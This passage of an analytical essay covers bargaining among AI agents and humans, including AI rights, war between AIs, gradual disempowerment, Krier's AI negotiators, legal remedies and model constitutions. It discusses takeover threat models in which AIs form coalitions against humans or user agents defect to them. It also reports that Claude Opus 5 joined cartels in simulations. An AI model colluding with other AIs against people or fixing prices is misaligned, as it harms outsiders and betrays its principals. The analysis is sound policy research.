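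Whether a party is included in an alliance depends on whether it would bring enough strength and whether the others believe its promises. If an AI is promised 50 by another AI and 60 by humans, and it can verify the other AI's promise but thinks the humans have only an even chance of keeping theirs, the humans' offer is worth 30 to it, and it will stay with the other AI. This is the strongest point in Yudkowsky's favour, and it doesn't depend on the AIs having similar goals.

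Some concern for humans can change the result. If the first AI counts each unit that humans get as half a unit of its own, an even split with humans is worth 50 + 25 = 75 to it, compared with 50 from the other AI. It would then prefer a deal with humans if it thought they were more than two-thirds likely to keep their promise.

An AI that cares about humans could help them even if it joined a coalition. Suppose the coalition would gain 1 by using up the Earth, and one member values human survival at 3. That member can pay the others 2 to leave the Earth alone, and every AI will prefer this. Ben could pay Ann to set aside her concern for the absent person because it was weaker than the gain. Here the concern is stronger, so the AI that cares pays the others. But the other AIs may then have a reason to threaten the Earth even if they have no use for it, like the seller who collected money by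 threatening to arm each country's enemy.

### Reasons to trade with humans or to spare them

Another hope is that even indifferent AIs would keep people around because trading with humans would benefit the AIs. This relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at every task. Suppose an AI does in one minute the maintenance work that takes a person an hour, and a minute of its time is worth $10 in research. Hiring someone to do the maintenance for $6 an hour leaves the AI $4 better off, even though the AI is sixty times faster.

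Comparative advantage shows that both sides do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger side will prefer trade to taking what the weaker side owns. If an AI saves 4 by hiring a worker for an hour but could earn 50 from the food, land and energy that keep the worker going for that hour, it gains more by taking those resources. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but few did enough to cover the cost of their feed.

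AIs might also lose very little by sparing humans, because the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light and the AIs might be able to collect the rest. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that AIs could still refuse a small loss, just as billionaires don't hand a few dollars to every stranger who asks, though they would never miss the money. The AIs have no reason to accept even a small loss unless at least one of them wants humans to survive, or humans can make harming them worse for the AIs than sparing them.

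Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for such a reason in the law. They propose that AIs with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. Under present law an AI is its owner's property, and the owner can break any promise to it or delete it, so each side expects the worst from the other. In their model, humans and AIs get payoffs of 3,000 each if they ignore each other and 1,000 each if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

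A single contract not to fight would not help, because nobody could enforce it against a side that had destroyed the other and the courts. But a court could enforce small contracts, such as one in which a human lets an AI use some computers in exchange for a new vaccine. In the model, whose numbers are only illustrative, each such exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has more than 5,000, which is more than it would get from a successful attack.

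The model leaves out that later gains may be worth less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally only require more exchanges, but sometimes no number of exchanges is enough. Let δ again be the value today of 1 earned in the next round. An endless series of exchanges is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Whether δ is that high depends on how often the parties trade, so frequency matters as much as duration. With one exchange a day, a gain a year from now must be worth at least about 80% of the same gain today. With one a month, it must be worth about 99%.

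Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even with these rights, because a side that expects an attack gets a payoff of 1,000 if it strikes first and nothing if it waits. They argue that granting the rights would also signal that humans intend to cooperate. They accept that trade would not protect humans from an AI that could defeat them with almost no loss to itself, had nothing to gain from their work, or depended for its growth on something people need to live, such as energy.

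Salib and Goldstein expect an AI economy with a vast number of deals between strangers, for which formal law would be vital. Dai's argument supports the opposite conclusion because he expects AIs that no longer need to deal as strangers. If he is right, humans would have to offer a merged AI enough to make it worth keeping courts just for humans.

The land example also suggests a limit to how hard humans should bargain. If competition between the AIs gives humans all 100, the AIs earn nothing from the arrangement, so they lose nothing by ending it. Humans might be safer with 80 and trading partners that want the trade to continue, provided some rule keeps the AIs from taking the humans' 80 as well.

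### Peace and war among AIs, as bystanders see them

Rivalry between AIs gives humans leverage, but it could also end in a war that destroys humanity. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of why wars happen to conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human ability. The model also fits conflict between two AIs.

Suppose two sides dispute a pot of 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20. Each side can expect half of 80, or 40, from fighting. Any split that gives both more than 40 is better for both than war. Two capable bargainers should find one, unless something prevents it.

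One obstacle is disagreement about who would win. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 56 from fighting, and no split of 100 can give both that much. Goldstein thinks this is especially likely between humans and AIs, because it is hard to estimate the odds in a war from AI test scores, and no earlier war offers guidance. Superintelligent AIs might judge one another's strength better, but each would also have a motive to bluff.

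The other obstacle is that one side may be unable to trust the other to keep the bargain, especially when their relative strength is changing. Suppose two AIs are dividing a pot of 100 a year for ten years, and a war would destroy a fifth of it and give the winner the rest. They are equally strong now, but from the second year on the faster-growing one would win nine times in ten. If the slower AI attacks now, it can expect half of the remaining 800, or 400. If it waits, it can get at most 100 in the first year. After that, its rival could expect 72 a year from a war and will accept no less, so the slower AI can get at most 28 a year, or 252 over nine years. Because waiting would bring it at most 352 in total, it attacks, even though the war destroys 200.

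The faster AI could prevent this war if it could make a binding commitment to leave its rival a larger share later. Reading each other's code might make that possible. The same ability that would let AIs form a coalition without humans might therefore also keep them from fighting.

The model includes only the two sides' losses. If two AIs would each lose 1 in a war and humans would lose 200, the AIs together save only 2 by avoiding it. Humans might then want the AIs to make peace even on bad terms. To compare the two dangers, suppose humans get 100 from rival AIs that stay at peace, and would lose this income and another 200 in a war.

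| What the AIs' pact leaves humans | Rivalry is better for humans if the chance of war is below |
|---|---|
| 65 | 12% |
| 50 | 17% |
| 10 | 30% |
| −200 | 100% |

In the last row, humans lose as much under the pact as in a war, so rivalry is better for them however likely war is. People who expect a coalition to leave humans a modest living should favor a pact at a lower risk of war than people who expect it to destroy humanity. *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, suggests that a world with several powerful AIs is likely to be safer for humanity. That judgement depends on how often such AIs would fight and how often they would form a coalition.

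Humans would do best if the AIs promised not to fight each other but kept competing for human business. Countries have long had something similar, with peace treaties between governments and competition laws that stop their firms from combining. But AIs able to enforce a peace agreement among themselves could probably enforce a pact against humans too, and human regulators might not be able to tell which one the AIs had made.

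### Losing influence through ordinary deals

Humans could also lose their influence without any pact or war. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. If AI systems take over these roles, that dependence weakens, even if no AI is hostile and no one plans the change.

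Each step can be an ordinary deal that benefits everyone who signs it. A company buys an AI service that does its accounts more cheaply, and its competitors must do the same or lose business. A ministry uses AI to draft rules, and a newspaper uses it to write articles. Nobody aims any of these deals at humans in general, and each has only a small effect on people who are not party to it.

Their combined effect can be large even while people get richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 and humans receive 60 as income. Every year output grows by half and the human share falls by a fifth. After ten years output is about 5,770 and humans receive about 370, about six times their starting income, but their share has dropped from 60% to about 6%.

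Firms would then mostly produce for whoever controls the other 94%, such as other firms and their AI systems. Those buyers can outbid people for land or electricity. A person whose income has grown sixfold can be worse off if her rent has grown tenfold. Checking whether each deal leaves anyone worse off would give little warning, since almost everyone could gain for years.

Governments might not correct this on their own. A state that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from a strike or a tax revolt, much as oil-funded states often depend little on their citizens' consent. Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce one another. Richer companies can spend more on influencing laws and public opinion, and weaker laws let them grow faster.

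People can keep some of the income from AI by owning shares in AI companies and voting for taxes on them. If humans kept 60% of the income in the example, they would have about 3,460 after ten years instead of 370. The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to arrange this early, because ownership and votes matter only while courts, police and officials still enforce them. Widely spread shares would help more than a few large holdings, which would leave most people as dependent on the owners as they would otherwise be on the AIs.

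## Proposals to give everyone an AI negotiator

Many of the people who lost out in these cases had no part in the bargaining. Patients could not join the talks between drug makers, and tenants had no say in the landlords' contracts for pricing software. If AI agents make bargaining easy enough, perhaps everyone affected by a deal could take part. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, developed this idea in a personal capacity in the 2025 Cosmos Institute essay on Coasean bargaining.

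### How Krier's agents would settle disputes

In Krier's proposal, each person has an AI agent that works only for her. It learns what she wants through many conversations and keeps learning as her wishes change. It then bargains with other people's agents over matters that are too small for anyone to negotiate today.

In one of his examples, a child on a street has asthma, and the parents' agent announces a high price for diesel trucks to drive through. A delivery truck's agent compares the residents' price with the cost of another route. If the detour costs 4, the truck pays to drive through when the residents ask 3 and takes the detour when they ask 6. Software could hold the money until both sides have done their part, and agents that cheat would lose their reputation. When a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero.

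Krier applies the same method to many other disputes. Taxis could pay to cross a London neighbourhood that now bans through traffic at certain times. Instead of a sugar tax, a health insurer's agent could offer a customer lower premiums if she lets her own agent discourage her from buying sweets. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access.

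Krier wants agents to decide community matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes rather than payments. But he also uses payments to settle whether a developer may put up an ugly building, so it is unclear which matters would go to a vote.

The residents get paid only because they have a right to keep the truck out. Krier leaves such starting rights to existing law and democratic politics. In the Justified Posteriors interview *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, he suggested that a right could change hands at an 11 p.m. curfew. Before 11, a neighbour who wants quiet would pay the host of a party, and after 11 the host would pay the neighbour.

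The state would also enforce the agents' contracts, prosecute crimes and ban acts that no payment should make acceptable, such as releasing a deadly virus. Companies that offer agents could add their own rules within the law, and each agent would follow its user within those rules.

Krier called the proposal aspirational in the interview. He expects agents to arrange meetings for people within a couple of years, but thinks bargaining over noise will take longer because local councils would have to adopt it. He also wants to keep some things out of the market, such as being a good neighbour.

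### What cheaper bargaining could bring

Economists expect both gains and harms. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, predict that AI agents will make it much cheaper to search, negotiate and enforce contracts. People who now choose unsuitable phone contracts would get better ones. An agent could also bargain for longer than a person would, for instance by starting to negotiate a summer rental more than a year ahead. Sellers might then earn more by improving their products than by persuading people to buy them.

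The same paper warns that cheap transactions can cause congestion. Suppose a job is worth 1,000 to an applicant, and an employer spends 5 to read each application. If applying takes time she values at 20, she applies only where her chance of getting the job is above 2%. If her agent can apply for 0.10, she gains by applying wherever her chance is above 0.01%. An application with a 0.1% chance gains her 0.90 on average but costs the employer 5. The employer may also overlook better-suited applicants in the pile.

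Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for actions that used to be free. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets its customers charge AI systems that read their pages. The researchers also expect sellers to make prices harder to compare, and warn that an agent that reveals its user's preferences may help a seller work out the most the user would pay.

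The British government's research agency ARIA is funding tools that agents would need for such deals. The programme's plan, *Scaling Trust* (2026), uses Krier's pollution fee as an example. The programme aims to let agents make and enforce contracts without a platform in between. One proposed use is a loan application in which the lender's agent proves that it has deleted the applicant's financial records.

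ARIA has nearly £50 million for the programme, which pays for open-source tools, basic research and a test site called the Arena. Andon Labs, the company behind the vending-machine simulations, is helping to build the Arena, which should open in early 2027. AI agents will run small businesses there, and some teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them.

The plan scores agents on how well they complete their tasks and whether they follow their security policies, such as not leaking data. An agent could do well on both and still agree to a deal that harms an outsider. ARIA recognises the related danger that agents with cryptographic skills might collude against humans, and asks how to keep the tools from widening inequality.

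### Too little money, or too weak an agent

Being able to bargain helps people less if they have little to offer. Suppose a factory would gain 3,000 by polluting the air above 100 households, and the law allows it to. Rich households that can spare 100 each could offer up to 10,000 and keep the factory away. Poor households that can spare 20 each could offer only 2,000, so the factory goes ahead, although the smoke does the same damage to their lungs. If we measure the poor households' loss by what they can pay, the factory adds 1,000 to total value.

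AI agents could bring the poor households together at almost no cost, but the households would still have only 2,000 between them. Krier imagines 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition and naming a non-negotiable price for accepting more pollution. This works if the factory needs their consent, but otherwise it can ignore them.

Krier accepts that starting rights affect who ends up richer, and that a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because she needs the cash. He suggests that governments or charities provide basic agents to people who cannot afford them, much as public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. An agent could make an offer for a poor household but would not give it more money to offer. Krier also suggests an allowance that people could spend as they like, which might help more. If each household could add 20 to its offer, the group could raise 4,000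 and stop the factory.

Weaker agents are a separate problem. In Project Deal, users with the weaker model got worse prices and did not seem to notice. When his interviewers raised this inequality, Krier said that the advantage of a better model would probably shrink over time. He pointed out that Elon Musk's phone is no better than anyone else's. He also thought that people would still be better off than with no agents at all.

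The comparison with phones fits tasks where an agent only has to be good enough, such as recommending a toothbrush. In a negotiation over price, however, one side's gain is the other's loss, so even a small advantage can be worth paying for. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that if more computing power makes an agent perform better, the price of agents could rise with the stakes of a deal, although they also expect diminishing returns. Some people may also end up worse off than before, such as a tenant who used to haggle with a busy landlord and now faces an agent that never tires.

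Some readers whose comments Cosmos Institute published with the essay raise the problem of enforcement. One asks what would stop someone with a more powerful agent from cheating the payment system itself. Krier relies on the courts to deal with broken contracts, but they can help only if somebody notices the fraud.

### Sellers that refuse to deal

Buyers gain little from having agents if sellers can choose which agents to deal with. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from agents that a platform lends them. A platform's agent is easy to use and knows the site well, but may steer the shopper towards whatever earns the platform most. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may also serve.

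Platforms already use lawsuits, technical rules and terms of service to keep outside agents away. Their complaint is reasonable, since an agent that reads a site's listings and then buys elsewhere uses information that the site paid to collect. But a ban also protects the platform's own agent from competition. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, Rothschild warns that platforms could stay powerful by restricting communication between agents, and would then keep a disproportionate share of the gains.

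Sellers may also find that haggling with each customer is not worth the effort. Another reader of Cosmos Institute's essay argues that bargaining with consumers is often not in suppliers' interest, even if refusing loses them some sales to a competitor. The reader suggests using large institutions as intermediaries. A seller would find it harder to ignore a buyers' group with 50,000 members than one shopper.

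Krier relies mainly on competition. He expects users to leave providers whose agents serve them badly, and the cost of switching to fall almost to zero. But the agent he describes spends years learning its user's habits and values, so she could lose a lot by leaving unless she can take that record with her. Rothschild expects the market to move towards agents that consumers control and that deal directly with businesses' agents. Shahidi and colleagues recommend rules that require different companies' systems to work together. Without such rules, competition most helps shoppers who have many sellers to choose from and who need the least help.

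### One holdout among thousands

Bringing everyone into a negotiation can also prevent a good deal. Suppose a developer would pay up to 200 to build next to ten homes. Nine of the owners would accept 10 each, and the tenth would accept 40. The building would cost the owners 130 in total, so it would raise total value by 70.

Krier proposes that the owners' agents form a bargaining club. Each owner privately names the least she would accept, and the software combines the answers into one offer. If the developer accepts it, all the owners get the same price. Krier argues that each owner will answer honestly, because inflating her figure might prevent the deal and would not increase her payment.

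Bargaining as a club does not remove the holdout, and the owner with the highest figure can raise the price for everyone. If nine owners need 10 each and the tenth needs 40, a single price for everyone would require the developer to pay 400, so it gives up. If the club paid each owner the amount she named, the total would be 130, but every owner would have a reason to exaggerate. A majority vote could set the price at 20 each, but then nine owners would gain 10 each and the tenth would lose 20 without having agreed to it.

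Unanimity is almost impossible in large groups. If each owner has one chance in a thousand of refusing any offer, a group of ten will accept unanimously 99% of the time, but a group of ten thousand will do so less than once in 20,000 attempts.

Krier suggests two ways to discourage holdouts. The first is an annual tax on the price an owner claims. At 2%, someone who demands 1 million would owe 20,000 a year. This discourages bluffing, but an honest owner who is deeply attached to her home would also owe more. The second requires a group that blocks a project to compensate the people who would have benefited from it, such as future tenants. Both would help get good projects built, but they would make owners pay to refuse.

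### People with no wishes to report

An agent cannot represent the wishes of someone who has none. Shahidi and colleagues treat learning what a user wants as a central problem in designing agents, and expect it to be harder when preferences are complex. Unborn people have not expressed any preferences, and a policy may affect who is born, so an agent could not know whom it was bargaining for.

Krier does not discuss future people in his essay. His scheme would give them some protection, because he wants the state to forbid catastrophic risks no matter what anyone offers to pay. But people alive now could bargain over slower losses, such as exhausted soil, and they would also vote on the starting rights.

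An agent for future people could still argue for things that almost anyone would need, such as clean water. In the Japanese experiment, the player who spoke for an imaginary future generation could persuade the others but had no money to pay them and no power to refuse. An AI agent in the same role would need money or a veto to do more than persuade, and people alive today would have to decide how much money or veto power to give it.

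### Protection for people who stay away

Other remedies protect people without requiring them to negotiate. One is a right to refuse that applies by default. The two firms whose deal would cost bystanders 30 could not sign it without the bystanders' permission, and silence would count as refusal. Poor bystanders would be as safe as rich ones, because the firms would have to approach them.

Requiring bystanders' permission also stops worthwhile deals if the firms cannot find the bystanders and pay them. The rule therefore works best when a deal affects a few people who are easy to identify. When a deal affects thousands, the rule brings back the holdout problem, in which one person can block the deal to demand a larger payment. If the rule covered unborn people, who can never give permission, it would forbid almost every deal.

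Users can also have a right to cancel deals their agents have made, as consumers in the European Union can with most online purchases within 14 days. Like having to approve each deal in advance, this helps only users who notice that a deal is bad.

Liability lets the firms sign a deal without asking bystanders but makes them pay for the harm. If they have to pay in full, they drop the deal that costs bystanders 30 and sign the one that costs 12, which leaves the firms with 8 after they pay. They choose the deal with the higher total value without talking to the bystanders.

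Liability deters a harmful deal only if the victims discover the harm, prove it and sue. If a deal earns the firms 20 and does 30 of harm, but they expect to pay for only a third of that harm, they still gain 10. Courts can restore the deterrent by awarding three times the damage, as American courts do in private competition cases.

It is less clear who should pay when an AI agent caused the harm. Shahidi and colleagues describe the choice between negligence, under which people pay only if they were careless, and strict liability, under which they pay regardless of fault. If the firms took reasonable care over the deal that costs bystanders 12, the bystanders bear the loss under negligence and the firms bear it under strict liability.

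A European Union directive of 2024 extends liability for defective products to software and its updates. It covers injuries and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses. Customers who overpaid because AI sellers fixed prices would have to rely on competition law instead.

Future people cannot sue a company that no longer exists when the harm appears, so the law could require companies to deposit money in advance. At 3% interest a year, about 52,000 set aside today would grow to 1 million in a century. But somebody would have to predict the damage, and the fund would have to last the century without a government or company spending it.

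### A trustee for future generations

A trustee can speak for people who cannot sue or refuse a bargain. Wales has had one, the Future Generations Commissioner, since 2016. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which created the post, requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can review what they do and recommend changes, which a public body must follow unless it has a good reason not to or decides on another way to meet the aim. The commissioner cannot veto a decision, and these powers do not cover private firms.

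The office's best-known case was the M4 relief road, a planned motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, publicly opposed it on behalf of future generations. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road against a planning inspector's advice, because of its cost and the damage it would do to the environment. Howe may have influenced him, but those reasons were sufficient on their own.

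The act has had less effect in court. Also in 2019, a High Court judge refused to let a challenge to a school closure proceed under it, and called the duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". The commissioner therefore has to rely mostly on persuasion and publicity. A trustee with a veto would have more power, but would be an unelected official who could overrule elected governments based on guesses about what unborn people need.

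### Rules inside the AI agent

Developers could also train AI agents to take outsiders into account, which does not require the outsiders to appear, sue or even exist yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes the people Claude acts for, called principals, from everyone else. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the wellbeing of other people too. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Anthropic also says Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf, and asks it to weigh possible harms to outsiders and society against the benefits of helping.

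The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on fixed limits. A model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions or from the Spec. It must not take illegal actions or help cause severe harm, but it also should not enforce law or morality, for example by reporting its user to the authorities. Under this approach, an outsider's protection depends heavily on whether a law or a listed limit covers the harm.

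Neither document specifies how much a user should give up to spare an outsider a loss. Ann's choice between the harmful and the harmless deal depended on that. An agent that gives some weight to outsiders' interests could therefore still agree to a deal that harms them far more than it benefits its user.

A further difficulty is that Krier relies on competition, which he expects to push agents towards loyalty to their users, and a firm that wants as much profit as possible could choose a model that gives outsiders no weight. The companies can also rewrite their documents, and outsiders generally cannot enforce them. Written principles do not guarantee behaviour either. Six months after Anthropic published its constitution, Claude Opus 5 took part in cartels in Andon Labs' simulations, though Opus 5.5 later refused to.

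### Which remedy protects whom

Most of these remedies depend on somebody who can enforce them. Krier takes one version of this problem from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Nobody can enforce a contract against the state, because the state is the enforcer, so its rulers can always break their promises. Krier replies that public records and automated audits would help deter abuse. AIs stronger than any court would pose the same problem, and a public record would not deter an AI that had nothing to fear from the people who read it.

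Giving everyone an AI agent might not help either. If humans could not check whether their agents were loyal, the agents might join the other AIs' coalition, as Yudkowsky's checker did.

| Remedy | Customers | Users of weaker agents | Future people | Humanity facing stronger AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI negotiator for everyone | Helps if sellers have to deal with it | Helps people who had no agent, but the gap in quality remains | Cannot learn their wishes, and has no money or veto | Works only if the agents stay loyal and the AIs need human consent |
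| A right to refuse | Strong for small groups; large ones face holdouts | Lets a user cancel a bad deal if she notices it | They cannot use it, and silence as refusal would block almost everything | Fails if the AIs can take what they want |
| Liability | Works if customers can prove their losses and sue together | Weak, because a poor price is rarely unlawful | Needs a deposit and a predictable harm | Fails if no court can make the AIs pay |
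| An official trustee | A competition authority can sue for them | A regulator could test agents and publish the results | Can argue for them, but the Welsh commissioner cannot block a decision | Can press for safeguards only while governments remain in control |
| Rules inside the AI agent | Can stop agents from fixing prices | Can require honesty, but the stronger agent still bargains for its own user | Can count predictable harms without anyone speaking up | Could still work when courts cannot, if training succeeds and the rules last |
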